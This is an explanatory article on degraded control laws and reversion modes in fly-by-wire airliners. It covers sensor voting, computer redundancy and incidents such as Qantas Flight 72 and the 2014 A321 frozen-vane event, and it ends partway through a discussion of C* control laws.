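# Degraded control laws and reversion modes in fly-by-wire aircraft

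## What is a flight control law?

A flight control law is the rule by which the computers in a fly-by-wire aircraft turn movements of the pilot's stick or yoke into movements of the control surfaces. The pilot's inputs reach the computers as electrical signals. The Airbus A320 brought digital fly-by-wire into airline service in 1988. Boeing followed with the 777 in the 1990s, and fly-by-wire is now the norm for new airliners.

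Fly-by-wire aircraft have more than one control law. The full one, which Airbus calls normal law and Boeing calls normal mode, needs a lot of equipment to be working. When enough of it fails, the aircraft changes to a simpler law that provides less protection and leaves more to the pilot. Engineers call this change a reversion.

### Control surfaces, lift and stall

*Flight Controls*, a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's handbook for pilots, classes three types of control surface as primary. Ailerons sit at the outer rear edge of each wing and move in opposite directions. The raised aileron reduces lift on its wing while the lowered one adds lift, so the aircraft rolls towards the side with less lift. The elevator, at the rear of the horizontal tail, controls pitch, the rise and fall of the nose. When the pilot pulls back, the elevator's rear edge goes up, the air pushes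 the tail down and the nose comes up. The rudder, on the fin, swings the nose left or right, a motion called yaw. Many aircraft also roll with the help of spoilers, panels on the wing that reduce lift when raised.

Most jet airliners also have a trimmable stabiliser. A motor tilts the whole horizontal tail to take steady loads off the elevator. According to the FAA's *Glossary*, the purpose is to let the aircraft fly hands-off at any given airspeed. The stabiliser stays where the motor leaves it, so an unsuitable setting persists until the pilot or a computer changes it.

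Lift depends heavily on the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The FAA's *Aerodynamics of Flight*, from the same handbook, gives the formula

L = ½ ρ V² S C_L

in which ρ is the density of the air, V the speed, S the wing area and C_L a coefficient that grows with the angle of attack. Twice the speed gives four times the lift. An aircraft that slows down in level flight therefore needs a larger angle to carry the same weight, and the FAA's drawing goes from 3° at high speed to 12° at low speed. There is a limit to this. At the critical angle, 20° for the wing that the FAA plots, the coefficient peaks, and past it lift falls away quickly. The wing has stalled. What decides a stall is the angle at which the air meets the wing, and a pilot cannot read that angle off the position of the nose: an aircraft that is sinking fast can have its nose near the horizon and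 still be deeply stalled.

Load factor is lift divided by weight, and pilots express it in g. Steady level flight is 1 g. In a 3 g pull-up from a dive, the seat presses on the pilot with three times the pilot's weight, and the wings carry three times the aircraft's weight. Designers choose a limit load factor, usually 2.5 g for an airliner, which the structure must bear without damage. US rules also require the structure to bear one and a half times that limit without failing, though parts may bend. Stalling speed increases with the square root of the load factor, so a wing that stalls at 100 knots in level flight stalls at 141 knots in a 2 g manoeuvre.

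The last idea needed is static stability. Suppose a gust pushes the nose up and the pilot does nothing. In an aircraft with positive static stability the nose starts back towards where it was, like a marble in a bowl. With neutral stability it stays where the gust left it, like a marble on a table. With negative stability it keeps going, like a marble on an upturned bowl. Most designers get the first behaviour by placing the centre of gravity ahead of the wing's lift and letting the tail push down to balance the two. If such an aircraft loses speed, the push on the tail weakens, the nose drops and the speed comes back. (Designers of some fighters have given this up and left the computers to supply the stability.)

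### From cables to computers

In a small aircraft, rods, cables and pulleys connect the stick to the control surfaces. Larger and faster aircraft needed more force than a pilot's arms could supply, so engineers added hydraulic power to move the surfaces, but cables still carried the pilot's commands. *Boeing B-777*, by the Boeing engineer Bartley (2001), lists the drawbacks of these cables: long runs are heavy, they stretch and need adjustment, and each added function, such as damping the tail's swing, needs its own actuator and wiring.

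Fly-by-wire replaces the cables between the pilot's controls and the control surfaces with an electronic system. Sensors measure the position of the stick or yoke, computers work out where each surface should go, and electrical signals drive the hydraulic actuators. Springs or motors give the pilot an artificial feel. This saves weight, but the larger change for the pilot is that the stick no longer has a fixed relation to the surfaces. Engineers can choose how the surfaces respond to the stick, and the relation they choose is called the control law.

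In Airbus's normal law, moving the sidestick fore and aft commands a load factor, and moving it sideways commands a roll rate. Code7700's *Airbus Control Laws*, which draws on an Airbus crew manual, states that elevator deflection is therefore not directly related to stick input. With cable controls, a modest pull on the stick moves the elevator by the same amount at any speed. If the speed doubles, the air acts on the elevator with about four times the force, so the aircraft responds far more sharply. In normal law, the same pull produces the same load factor at both speeds, and the computers find the elevator angle that gives it.

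*Flight Control Laws*, an entry in the online aviation safety encyclopedia SKYbrary, describes how the Airbus A330 behaves. With the stick at neutral, the computers hold 1 g. They also move the stabiliser, so the pilot does not have to trim when the speed or flap setting changes. In turns of up to 33° of bank, the pilot does not need to pull back on the stick to hold altitude. From 100 feet down, the law changes so that the stick acts directly on the elevator and the landing feels familiar.

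When a stable aircraft with cable controls slows, its nose drops, which gives a pilot who has released the stick a cue that the speed has changed. A control law that holds the flight path through speed changes removes this cue. Boeing deliberately kept it in the 777. According to Bartley, the 777's yoke commands mainly pitch rate at low speed and mainly load factor at high speed, but the law also has a reference speed, which the pilot sets with the trim switches. If the aircraft slows below this speed, the computers lower the nose, and if it speeds up above it, they raise the nose.

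### What the protections prevent

Normal law also includes envelope protections, which stop the pilot from exceeding limits on angle of attack, speed, load factor or attitude. The table combines Airbus's explanation of their purpose with SKYbrary's figures for the A330.

| Protection | What it does | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| High angle of attack | Holds the angle below the stall even with the stick fully back | Stall, including in wind shear |
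| High speed | Adds a nose-up command and weakens nose-down stick | Control difficulties and excessive air loads |
| Pitch attitude | Stops at 30° nose up and 15° nose down | Climbs and descents that are too steep |
| Bank angle | Stops at 67°, or 45° when either of the first two is active | Excessive banking and rolling inverted |
| Load factor | Keeps g within the aircraft's limits | Structural damage |
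| Low energy | Sounds a "speed" warning, then can apply full thrust automatically | Too little speed and thrust close to the ground |

Angle-of-attack protection takes priority over the other protections. At the 67° bank limit, the load factor in a level turn (1 divided by the cosine of the bank angle) is about 2.6, which is almost exactly the structural limit.

Airbus states that the protections remain available after any single system failure, but that some or all may be lost after certain multiple failures. SKYbrary, however, lists a few single faults on the A330, including a fault in one elevator, that remove some protection. Airbus also states that the latest generations of aircraft with these protections have 89% fewer loss-of-control accidents. This figure comes from the manufacturer, and newer aircraft differ from older ones in many ways besides their control laws, so it does not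 show how much of the reduction is due to the protections.

### Autopilot, control law and protections

The control law is separate from the autopilot and autothrust. The autopilot steers to a chosen altitude, heading or route, and autothrust sets engine power to hold a speed, both jobs that a pilot could do by hand. The control law operates whether the pilot or the autopilot is steering. On the 777, for instance, the autopilot sends its commands to the same flight computers that read the yoke, and those computers work out the surface movements in the same way. Protections are functions within the control law. An aircraft can lose them and keep the rest of the law, so that the stick still commands a load factor but the law no longer prevents a stall.

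Losing the autopilot does not by itself change the control law. Suppose an A330 on autopilot slows until the angle of attack comes near the limit. The angle-of-attack protection activates and the autopilot disconnects, but the aircraft stays in normal law. A pilot now has to fly manually, but the stick behaves as it did before and the protections still work.

A failure that changes the control law often disconnects the autopilot too. On the 777 it always does. On an Airbus in alternate law, the intermediate law with fewer protections, it depends on the failure. When the autopilot disconnects, the crew therefore cannot tell from that alone whether they only need to fly manually or whether the aircraft will also respond differently and has lost protections.

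### Hard limits or heavy controls

Airbus and Boeing disagree about whether pilots should be able to override the limits of the flight envelope. In normal law, an Airbus stops at the limit even if the pilot moves the sidestick fully back or fully to one side. On the Boeing 777, a motor pushes back on the wheel if the pilot rolls past a set bank angle, but the pilot can keep rolling by pushing harder. Stall and overspeed protection work in a similar way, through the force on the column. Bartley uses "protection" only for the Boeing design and calls the Airbus kind "limiting", though Airbus and SKYbrary use "protection" for both.

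Boeing's argument for letting pilots exceed the load limit is that designers cannot foresee everything. Aviation Today (1999), a trade publication, gave the example of a 777 pilot about to hit terrain, who can pull 5 g if necessary. Captain Ron Rogers, an A320 pilot who worked on aircraft evaluation for the Air Line Pilots Association, said that pulling more than 3.8 g (the 2.5 g limit multiplied by a safety factor of 1.5) may damage an aircraft's structure, but hitting terrain damages it more. In a similar emergency in 1985, the crew of China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747SP, recovered from a near-vertical dive off California by pulling about twice the design limit. This damaged the tail, but the crew landed the aircraft.

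Airbus has answered that its protections would have kept the aircraft from entering that dive. That may well be right, but only if the protections were working at the time.

Its better argument is that hard limits let pilots act without hesitating. Few airline pilots have felt 2.5 g, and one who fears a stall or a broken wing will pull gingerly and lose time. With hard limits the pilot can pull the stick fully back at once. How much a 2.5 g limit restricts the pilot depends on speed. The highest load factor a wing can produce before it stalls is the square of the ratio of its speed to its stalling speed. At 1.3 times stalling speed, roughly an airliner's margin on approach, that is 1.7 g, and pulling harder stalls the wing without adding lift. A 2.5 g limit restricts the pilot only above about 1.6 times stalling speed. Rogers's point is therefore a good one for fast flight, but for a slow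 aircraft near the ground the limit that matters is angle of attack, and there the Airbus design looks stronger.

Stall protection does not by itself get an aircraft out of a bad position. *A fly-by-wire future?*, from the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, describes the A320 that flew a slow pass at 30 feet at an air show at Mulhouse in 1988. The protection limited the nose-up commands and the aircraft did not stall, but it settled into trees because full power came too late, and three passengers died.

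### What can fail

Each of these functions depends on equipment, and pilots must be able to control the aircraft with any or all of the protections gone. The things that can fail are these:

- Sensors: the probes that measure airspeed and angle of attack, the inertial units that measure attitude and acceleration, and the transducers that read the pilot's controls. A sensor can go dead, or it can keep sending values that are wrong.
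- Computers: the A330 has five for flight control. The 777 has three that calculate the control laws and four electronic units that drive the actuators.
- Electrical power: generators on the engines, then batteries, then a ram air turbine, a small windmill that drops into the airstream.
- Hydraulics: the fluid under pressure that moves the surfaces. The 777 has three systems.
- Actuators: the jacks that push each surface. On the 777 each elevator has two and the rudder has three.

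## How does an aircraft decide that a sensor or computer has failed?

A dead sensor is easy to detect. On the A330, the units that process sensor readings label each value as valid or invalid, and the flight control computers ignore the invalid ones. A sensor that keeps sending plausible but wrong values is harder to detect, because the computers have no independent way to check the true speed or angle of attack. They can only compare measurements with each other, so designers install duplicate sensors and write rules for what happens when their readings disagree.

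### Two channels in each computer

The A330 has three primary and two secondary flight control computers. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011), a report on an A330 that twice pitched down by itself, describes how they share the work. One primary computer acts as master. It uses the stick movements and sensor data to calculate where each control surface should go, and sends these orders to whichever computer drives that surface. If the master fails, another primary computer takes over. Control of the elevators can pass from the first primary computer to the second, then to either secondary computer.

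Each computer has two channels, with separate processors, memories and power supplies. The command channel calculates the orders for the control surfaces, and the monitor channel repeats the calculation and compares the results. If the orders from the master computer's two channels differ by more than a set amount for longer than a set time, that computer stops working altogether. The monitor channel also checks the positions of the control surfaces. If an elevator is not where the monitor channel calculates it should be, the computer stops controlling the elevators but continues its other functions.

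Comparing a computer's two channels can reveal a disagreement but not which channel is wrong, so the safe response is to disconnect both. *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, a paper by the Airbus engineers Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, describes how the channel that detects the fault opens relays that cut the computer off from the rest of the aircraft. Another computer, already powered and running, then takes over with little or no jerk in the control surfaces. Airbus keeps the standby computers powered partly so that hidden faults show up before those computers are needed.

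The A340-600, a longer relative of the A330, has four computers that can control pitch, and one is enough to fly the aircraft. Traverse and colleagues state that three would meet the safety targets and Airbus added the fourth so that the aircraft could depart with one broken.

The limits on disagreement must be loose enough that small differences in timing don't shut down healthy computers, but tight enough to catch a real fault before it moves a control surface. Traverse and colleagues admit that tuning these checks has been difficult and that over-sensitive ones are a burden to airlines.

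### Different hardware and software

Duplicate sensors and computers help only if they do not all fail together. Three identical computers running the same program will make the same mistake at the same time, so comparing their outputs will not reveal it. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one cause disables or corrupts several redundant parts in the same way.

Airbus's main defence inside the computers is dissimilarity. The primary and secondary computers have different hardware and software. The secondary computers also leave out functions such as envelope protection, and Traverse and colleagues argue that this simplicity makes them more robust. Within each computer, the two channels have basically the same hardware design, but separate teams wrote their software. Airbus also places the computers in different parts of the aircraft and routes the wiring and hydraulic lines apart,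 so that one damaging event is less likely to damage them all.

Two incidents in airline service support the approach. On an A320, the air conditioning failed and the heat caused both of the computers that normally drive the elevators and ailerons to fail. A batch of these computers contained a component that did not fully meet the specified temperature range. On an A340, an unusual hardware failure in a single component temporarily trapped the logic of all three primary computers, which recovered after a reset. In both cases the aircraft still had computers of the other type. The account comes from the manufacturer's engineers and gives little detail, but it shows that identical computers have failed together in flight.

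Keeping computers different is becoming harder because there are fewer suppliers of electronic components. Two design teams that choose parts independently may well end up with some of the same ones, so Airbus has the teams agree in advance to pick different components.

Dissimilar software does not protect against errors in the specification, because the two teams that program an A330 computer's command and monitor channels work from the same one. If one team makes a coding error, the channels' outputs will probably differ and expose it. If the specification is wrong, both channels will produce the same wrong output, and comparing them will not reveal the error.

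### The vote on airspeed

Aircraft usually identify a failed sensor by a vote among three. The A330 measures airspeed with Pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that take in the pressure of the oncoming air. Three air data units each calculate a speed from their own probe. If ice crystals block a probe, the measured pressure drops, and so does the calculated speed. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by BEA, the French investigators of the Air France 447 crash, gives an example for an A330 at 35,000 feet. The correct reading is 272 knots, and a badly blocked probe gives 97.

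The primary computers normally use the median, the middle of the three values. If one probe ices up and the readings are 272, 272 and 97 knots, the median is still 272, so the false reading does no harm even before the computers identify it. A plain average would be 214 knots.

When one reading strays too far from the other two, the computers reject it and use the average of the remaining pair. Here that is again 272 knots, and the aircraft stays in normal law, but it no longer has a spare reading. If a second probe ices up, the two remaining readings are 272 and 97, with no third to show which is wrong. The computers reject both and change to alternate 2, the lesser of the two versions of alternate law. The aircraft may still be flying well, but according to ATSB, the computers change laws because the system can no longer provide the envelope protections with the required reliability.

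The computers also change to alternate 2 if the voted speed falls by more than 30 knots in one second. An airliner in cruise does not normally slow down that fast, so such a fall suggests that the measurement is wrong.

The autopilot's computers test the air data separately. At least two air data units must pass these tests, or the autopilot and autothrust disconnect. The pilots can re-engage both systems once two speeds agree again. However, when the flight control computers reject an air data unit under their general monitoring rules, they reject it for the rest of the flight. An ice blockage usually clears in a minute or two, but its effect on the control law can last much longer.

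Some functions don't use the median. The A330's stall warning, for example, uses the highest valid angle-of-attack reading. This makes missed warnings less likely but false ones more likely, which is a sensible trade-off for a warning but would be a poor one for a function that moves the elevators.

### When the correct reading loses

Suppose two probes ice up together and the readings become 97, 97 and 272 knots. The correct reading, 272, is now far from the median of 97, so the computers reject it and average the two false ones.

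Whether the aircraft detects the error depends on how quickly the measured speeds fell. A sudden drop from 272 to 97 knots far exceeds 30 knots in a second, so the separate check would put the aircraft in alternate 2. If the same drop were spread evenly over six seconds or more, it would stay below that limit, and under these two rules alone the aircraft would remain in normal law with a measured speed 175 knots too low.

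| Readings in knots | What the rules do | Speed used | Control law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 272, 272, 97 | Reject 97 and average the others | 272 | Normal |
| 272, 97, with the third already rejected | Reject both | None | Alternate 2 |
| 97, 97, 272 after a sudden fall | Vote favours 97, but the rate check trips | None reliable | Alternate 2 |
| 97, 97, 272 after a slow fall | Reject 272 and average the others | 97 | Normal |

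The last row requires two probes to fail at nearly the same time and in nearly the same way. If one iced up well before the other, the computers would already have rejected it, and the second blockage would cause a disagreement they could detect. Voting therefore handles successive faults better than simultaneous ones.

Airbus met a similar problem with angle of attack during flight tests. The A330 and A340 have one angle-of-attack vane on the left of the fuselage and two close together on the right. If the aircraft slips sideways through the air, the two on the right can both be wrong by a similar amount. On an A340 test flight in December 1991, both were temporarily wrong in this way, and the computers rejected the unit with the correct reading. Airbus rewrote the rules, which had come from the A320, and the new version contained the flaw behind the Qantas accident.

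### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units began to send brief false values, or spikes, among correct ones. The unit labelled the false air data as valid. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots heard stall and overspeed warnings that made no sense. Two minutes later the nose dropped suddenly, and for about two seconds the aircraft did not respond to the captain's stick. The movement threw people who were not wearing seat belts against the ceiling and injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. A second, weaker pitch-down followed less than three minutes later, and the crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia.

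The rules that Airbus had written after the 1991 test flight did not use the median for angle of attack. They used the average of vane 1, on the left, and vane 2, on the right, so that errors from sideslip would partly cancel. The third vane served only as a check. The computers compared the three values 25 times a second and handled a stray reading as follows:

1. If vane 1 or vane 2 differed too much from the median of all three, the computers set both current readings aside and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
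2. If any vane's reading stayed wrong for more than one second, they rejected its air data unit for the rest of the flight.
3. At the end of the 1.2 seconds, they took the current average of the two working readings as valid. For that one sample they did not compare the values again or limit how far the result could jump.

When a spike of less than a second was followed by another that was present exactly when the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers accepted the second spike as true. A single spike did no harm because it was over before the computers checked the reading again. Nor did a reading that jumped and stayed wrong, because the computers rejected the unit before the 1.2 seconds were up.

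Airbus reproduced the first pitch-down in simulations. The faulty unit was sending an angle of attack of 50.6°, while the other reading was 2.3°. Their average is about 26°, far above the stall angle. Angle-of-attack protection responded with 4° of nose-down elevator, and a function that counters pitch-up at high speed added 6°. These responses would have been correct if the figure had been right, but the aircraft was nowhere near a stall. The ATSB notes that an accepted value above 30° would have put the aircraft in alternate law and switched off the angle-of-attack protection, so a larger error would have produced a smaller pitch-down.

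The paired channels' clocks are deliberately not synchronised, so the two channels sampled the spikes at slightly different moments and calculated different elevator positions. The computers treated these differences as faults of their own. One after another, primary computers stopped controlling the elevators or serving as master. During the second pitch-down, the role of master returned to a computer that had already recorded a pitch fault and could no longer run normal law, so the aircraft changed to alternate law. This removed the angle-of-attack protection, but for the wrong reason, because the computers were working as designed and the air data unit that had produced the spikes was still sending data.

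The pilots could have prevented the pitch-downs only by switching off the air data part of that unit. They had no cockpit indication that they should, and no procedure covered the situation. Airbus issued one afterwards. When the same fault appeared on another Qantas A330 that December, the crew switched off the air data part after 28 seconds, and no pitch-down followed.

The ATSB never established what triggered the fault in the unit. Its processor had apparently labelled the value of one measurement as another, and the built-in tests did not check for this error. The fault appeared three times in more than 128 million hours of operation. It caused a pitch-down once in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340.

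Before the flaw was found, Airbus had considered single spikes and steadily drifting values, and had concluded that no fault in one unit could defeat the rules. The manufacturer of the air data unit had not identified repeated spikes as a possible failure of the unit. Engineers can hardly test every possible sequence of inputs to a whole flight control system, but the ATSB concluded that systematically examining this small set of rules, particularly the change from the stored value back to live data, would probably have revealed the problem. This conclusion is persuasive because the rules had just changed and there were only a few states to examine.

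ATSB (2011) reports that the redesigned rules withstand incorrect data from any one of the three units. This finding does not cover two units being wrong at the same time.

### Two vanes frozen at the same angle

On 5 November 2014, an A321 took off from Bilbao with 109 people on board. About eight minutes later, as it climbed through roughly 19,500 feet, angle-of-attack vanes 1 and 2 froze in nearly the same position, according to an interim report by the German accident investigation bureau (BFU, 2015). From then on, the system used an angle of attack of about 4.5°, regardless of the actual angle.

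At first this had no visible effect. The angle at which the protection starts to act falls as the Mach number (the aircraft's speed as a fraction of the speed of sound) rises. By the time the aircraft was approaching 31,000 feet, this threshold had fallen to 4.2°, 0.3° below the frozen value. While the autopilot is engaged, the protection does not act until the angle is 1° above the threshold. When the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot, this margin no longer applied and the protection pushed the nose down.

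Normally, lowering the nose reduces the angle of attack and the protection eases off. Here the measured angle could not change, so the nose-down command continued. The co-pilot pulled the stick three-quarters of the way back, but the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. The captain took over, pulled fully back and levelled off at about 27,000 feet. He then had to hold the stick more than halfway back for most of an hour.

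Full back stick worked because it commands the maximum permitted angle of attack, which was 5.8° when the protection activated, still above the frozen reading. That maximum falls as the Mach number rises. If it had fallen below the frozen reading, the system would have kept lowering the nose to reduce the angle of attack, even with full back stick. Airbus later warned operators that this could happen.

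The third vane was moving normally, but the computers rejected its air data unit about a minute after the autopilot disconnected. The A321's computers compared each vane's angle with the average of all three. When two vanes are stuck at the same angle, the average is twice as far from the third vane as from the stuck ones, so the correct vane always reaches the rejection limit first.

The crew exchanged text messages with the airline's technicians, who first suggested switching off air data unit 3, the one with the working vane. The crew did so, but it changed nothing. The technicians then looked at the three angles and realised that the other two vanes might have frozen. When the crew switched off unit 2, only one unit remained in use, and the aircraft changed to alternate law. The false protection stopped, the captain could release the stick, and the autopilot worked again. The aircraft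 landed safely.

In December 2014 Airbus turned this into a procedure. If the protection activates wrongly in this way, the crew must switch off two of the three air data units to force the aircraft into alternate law. The European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) made the procedure mandatory the next day. EASA's *Navigation* (2015), a directive on replacing angle-of-attack sensors, superseded this emergency order. According to BFU, an examination of the A321's own vanes had found no contamination, damage or defect that would explain the blockage.

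Under the procedure, pilots deliberately give up stall protection. This is clearly right here, because a protection acting on false data can force the aircraft into the ground, whereas a pilot in alternate law can at least hold it level. The procedure works only if the crew recognises what is wrong, which on the A321 took almost an hour and help from the ground.

This was not the first failure of its kind. Flight Safety Foundation describes how water used to rinse the aircraft froze inside two vanes on XL Airways Flight 888T. In an emergency directive, EASA (2012) describes an A330 on which all the vanes stuck during a climb and the protection activated as the Mach number rose. The agency suspected that the conical plates fitted with the sensors had caused the vanes to stick.

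These cases cast doubt on a calculation in Airbus's original safety assessment for the A330 and A340. Airbus had estimated that two air data units would send wrong angles of attack at the same time less than once in a billion flight hours. A rate that low is plausible if the two failures have separate causes. As an illustration, if each unit went wrong independently once in 100,000 hours, the chance of both going wrong in the same hour would be 1 in 10 billion. But if one patch of icing or one bad wash can stop both vanes, the two probabilities can't simply be multiplied, and the chance of a double failure is the chance of meeting that cause.

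### Checking against another kind of measurement

When a single cause affects all the identical probes, comparing their readings with a different kind of measurement can help more than adding a fourth one, which would do little. Traverse and colleagues report that when an Airbus aircraft has only one air data and inertial unit left, the computers cannot vote, so they partly check its data against independent sources, particularly an accelerometer.

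The ATSB lists several additions that would have prevented or reduced the Qantas pitch-downs, including limits on how fast each reading may change, a check that values lie in a reasonable range, and a comparison between angle of attack and pitch. An angle of 50.6° in level cruise would have failed almost any such test. The argument against adding checks is that each one makes the system more complex and can introduce its own errors. The 1.2-second memory, for example, was part of a fix for a bad vote.

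A substitute measurement goes further, because it can replace the lost one. Airspeed is a good candidate, since the lift formula links it to angle of attack. Writing lift as weight W times load factor n and solving for speed gives

V = √(2nW / (ρ S C_L))

An accelerometer supplies n. The computers can estimate W from the take-off weight and the fuel burned, and the air density ρ from outside pressure and temperature. The wing area S is fixed, and the angle of attack gives the lift coefficient C_L, so none of these values requires the pressure from a Pitot probe.

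In the earlier example, where the probes read 97, 97 and 272 knots, a calculated speed near 272 would be good evidence for keeping the odd reading and rejecting the two that agree. If all three probes are blocked, the computer still has the calculated speed as an approximation. A designer could use that speed to keep a fuller control law running instead of reverting at once to a more limited one, if it is accurate enough for the protections that depend on it.

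The accuracy of the speed estimate varies with the phase of flight. According to BEA, an aircraft must slow by about 25 knots in cruise to increase its angle of attack by 1°, but by only 5 knots at take-off or on approach. A vane error of 1° would therefore shift the calculated speed by the same amounts. In cruise, the estimate is accurate enough to tell 272 knots from 97, but not to fly close to a limit. At high speed it also needs a correction, because the lift at a given angle changes with the Mach number, which the aircraft normally works out from the same Pitot probes.

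The substitute speed also depends on the vanes being accurate. On the A321 in 2014, two vanes stuck at 4.5° would have produced a steady, believable speed that bore little relation to the real one. Pitot probes and vanes work differently, and one can be blocked while the other still works, but both sit in the same airstream and rely on heating to keep ice away. A designer who substitutes one for the other has to show that a single encounter with ice is unlikely to disable both.

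## What does the pilot lose at each step down?

Sommerville (2004), in *Software Engineering Case Studies*, notes that an aircraft in flight can't simply stop if its computers fail, as a train can, so a fly-by-wire system must keep essential functions going with whatever equipment still works. The A330 has four steps below normal law: alternate 1, alternate 2, direct law and a backup that bypasses the flight control computers. A serious failure can cause the system to skip steps. A separate abnormal attitudes law takes over when the aircraft is far outside its normal range of flight.

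How far the aircraft steps down depends largely on which measurements and control surfaces it still has. Accelerometers work without air data, so the computers can still limit load factor after losing airspeed data. Stall protection is one of the first protections lost because it needs both a reliable angle of attack and the positions of the slats and flaps. These panels, which pilots extend from the wing for slow flight, change the angle at which the wing stalls.

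The table shows the steps on the A330. It combines triggers from SKYbrary with information from the 2005 Airbus training manual, which Code7700 (Albright, 2015) reproduces.

| Law | Typical triggers | Stick fore and aft | Stick sideways | Protections left | What replaces the others | Pitch trim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | No relevant failure | Load factor | Roll rate | All | Nothing needed | Automatic |
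| Alternate 1 | Fault in one elevator, the stabiliser or the slat and flap sensors | Load factor | Roll rate | Load factor, bank angle | Stall and overspeed warnings, often with gentle corrections | Automatic |
| Alternate 2 | Faults in two air data or two inertial units, or in all spoilers; both engines out | Load factor | Ailerons and spoilers directly | Load factor | The same warnings; some failures remove the corrections | Automatic |
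| Direct | Loss of all three inertial units or all three primary computers; faults in both elevators | Elevator directly | Ailerons and spoilers directly | None | Stall and overspeed warnings | Manual |
| Mechanical backup | Loss of all electrical power or all five computers | No effect; the trim wheel moves the stabiliser | No effect; the pedals move the rudder | None | Nothing | Manual |
| Abnormal attitudes | Extreme attitude, speed or angle of attack | Load factor | Ailerons and spoilers directly | Load factor | Stall and overspeed warnings | Manual |

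Published accounts disagree about some of the triggers. SKYbrary lists a fault in one air data unit under alternate 1, but BEA says the computers reject one faulty speed and carry on with the other two. The training manual gives the failure of all three air data units as an example of a trigger for direct law, whereas BEA says the aircraft is in alternate 2 after the computers reject the last two speeds. Traverse and colleagues may explain the second difference, because they place the change to direct law at the loss of all three combined units, which supply inertial data as well as air data. Losing inertial data is worse for a load-factor law than losing air data, because the computers can no longer properly measure how the aircraft is responding.

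### Alternate law: the same feel without the limits

A pilot may not feel the change from normal to alternate law in pitch. In Airbus' *High-altitude manual flying*, the company's former chief test pilot Jacques Rosay describes the two laws as practically identical in pitch if the aircraft stays within its operating limits and the pilot does not manoeuvre sharply. The same pull gives the same load factor, and the computers still trim the aircraft.

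The difference appears near the limits, for example when an aircraft slows in level flight with the engines at idle. In normal law, the automatic trim stops at a set angle of attack, so the pilot has to pull to stay level and can feel that something has changed. If the pilot keeps pulling, the stall protection activates.

In alternate law, a pilot who keeps pulling can stall the aircraft. A warning replaces the limit. A voice calls "stall, stall", a cricket sound follows and a light comes on. According to the training manual, the warning starts at 1.03 times the stalling speed in 1 g flight. At that speed the wing can produce 1.03², or 1.06, times the lift it needs, so pulling 0.06 g more would stall it. In cruise at Mach 0.8, BEA puts the gap between the normal angle of attack and the warning at about 1.5°, equivalent to losing around 40 knots. Rosay cautions that fairly mild manoeuvres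 can set off the warning near the aircraft's maximum recommended altitude. He advises crews in degraded laws to stay about 4,000 feet below that altitude.

If all three measured airspeeds fall below 60 knots, the system treats the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and the stall warning stops working. Airbus chose this rule because the vanes need enough airflow to give a true reading.

Losing the limit also makes one trained response dangerous. Airbus trains pilots to pull the stick fully back and hold it there when they get a ground proximity "pull up" warning. In alternate law, this still keeps the load factor within limits, but it can stall the wing.

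Some versions of alternate law push the aircraft gently away from the limits. The Airline Pilots' *A320 Flight Control Laws* describes a nose-down command that begins 5 to 10 knots above the stall-warning speed, and a nose-up command above the maximum operating speed. The pilot can override both. The low-speed command depends on airspeed data, so it is lost if a failure removes that data.

In alternate 2 after a loss of airspeed data, the law still keeps the nose from dropping as the aircraft slows, but it no longer has the stall limit that made this acceptable in normal law. Direct law is more forgiving in this respect, because the nose tends to drop as speed falls.

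The two versions of alternate law differ mainly in roll. In alternate 1, the stick still commands a roll rate, and the aircraft holds its bank when the pilot lets go. In alternate 2, the stick moves the ailerons and spoilers directly. Airbus warns in the training manual that the aircraft then seems very sensitive and no longer holds its bank. Rosay calls the response a little sharper but still easy to control. But he adds that airline pilots never fly degraded laws on commercial flights, so the manual's warning is probably the better guide to what they will notice.

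An aircraft can change to alternate law within seconds of take-off. Airbus' *Look out for Ice Ridges on the Lower Nose Fuselage* (2018) describes an A320 that had stood overnight in snow. Ground staff de-iced the wings, fin and stabilisers but not the fuselage. At lift-off the aircraft changed to alternate law and the crew received a caution that autothrust was off.

### Direct law and abnormal attitudes

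In direct law, the pilot loses automatic trim and has to trim by hand. Adding thrust raises the nose and reducing it lowers the nose. The pilot must correct with the stick, then turn the trim wheel until the stick can return to neutral. Airbus compares the handling to that of a conventional aircraft, but warns that the controls are very powerful and need small inputs at high speed.

Crews who start an approach in alternate law finish it in direct law. The A330 switches at 100 feet, where normal law also gives the stick direct control of the elevator. The A320 switches earlier, when the crew lowers the landing gear with the autopilot off. An A320 crew may therefore have to adapt to a second change in handling, and start trimming by hand, during the approach.

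The abnormal attitudes law is for an aircraft that is already out of control or close to it. The Wise Pilot's *Abnormal Attitudes Law* lists the conditions that activate it:

- bank beyond 125°
- the nose more than 50° up or 30° down
- speed above 440 knots, or below 60 to 90 knots depending on pitch attitude
- Mach number above 0.91
- angle of attack above 30° to 40°, or below -10°

A law that holds 1 g makes sense only when the aircraft is roughly upright. If the aircraft is upside down, 1 g of lift points at the ground and adds to gravity. BEA describes the replacement law as a form of alternate 2 with maximum roll authority and no automatic trim, so the pilot can roll upright quickly and the computers do not move the stabiliser in the meantime. The replacement law disengages when the aircraft returns to its normal range, but some restrictions last for the rest of the flight.

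### What a pull on the stick commands

Rosay calls normal and alternate law "C* laws" (pronounced "C-star"). To say that the stick commands load factor is a simplification. It commands a blend of load factor and pitch rate:

C* = n + (V_c / g) q

Here n is the load factor, q the pitch rate in radians per second, g the acceleration due to gravity and V_c a fixed speed called the crossover speed. The stick position sets a target for C*. The computers measure n with accelerometers and q with gyros, and move the elevator until the measured C* matches the target.

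A steady pull-up shows why the blend is useful. An aircraft flying at speed V needs an upward acceleration of Vq to turn its path upwards at the rate q. The load factor therefore rises by Δn = Vq/g, and C* rises by

ΔC* = Vq/g + V_c q/g = (V + V_c) q/g

The pitch-rate and load-factor terms are equal when V equals V_c. The pitch-rate term is larger at lower speeds, and the load-factor term is larger at higher speeds.

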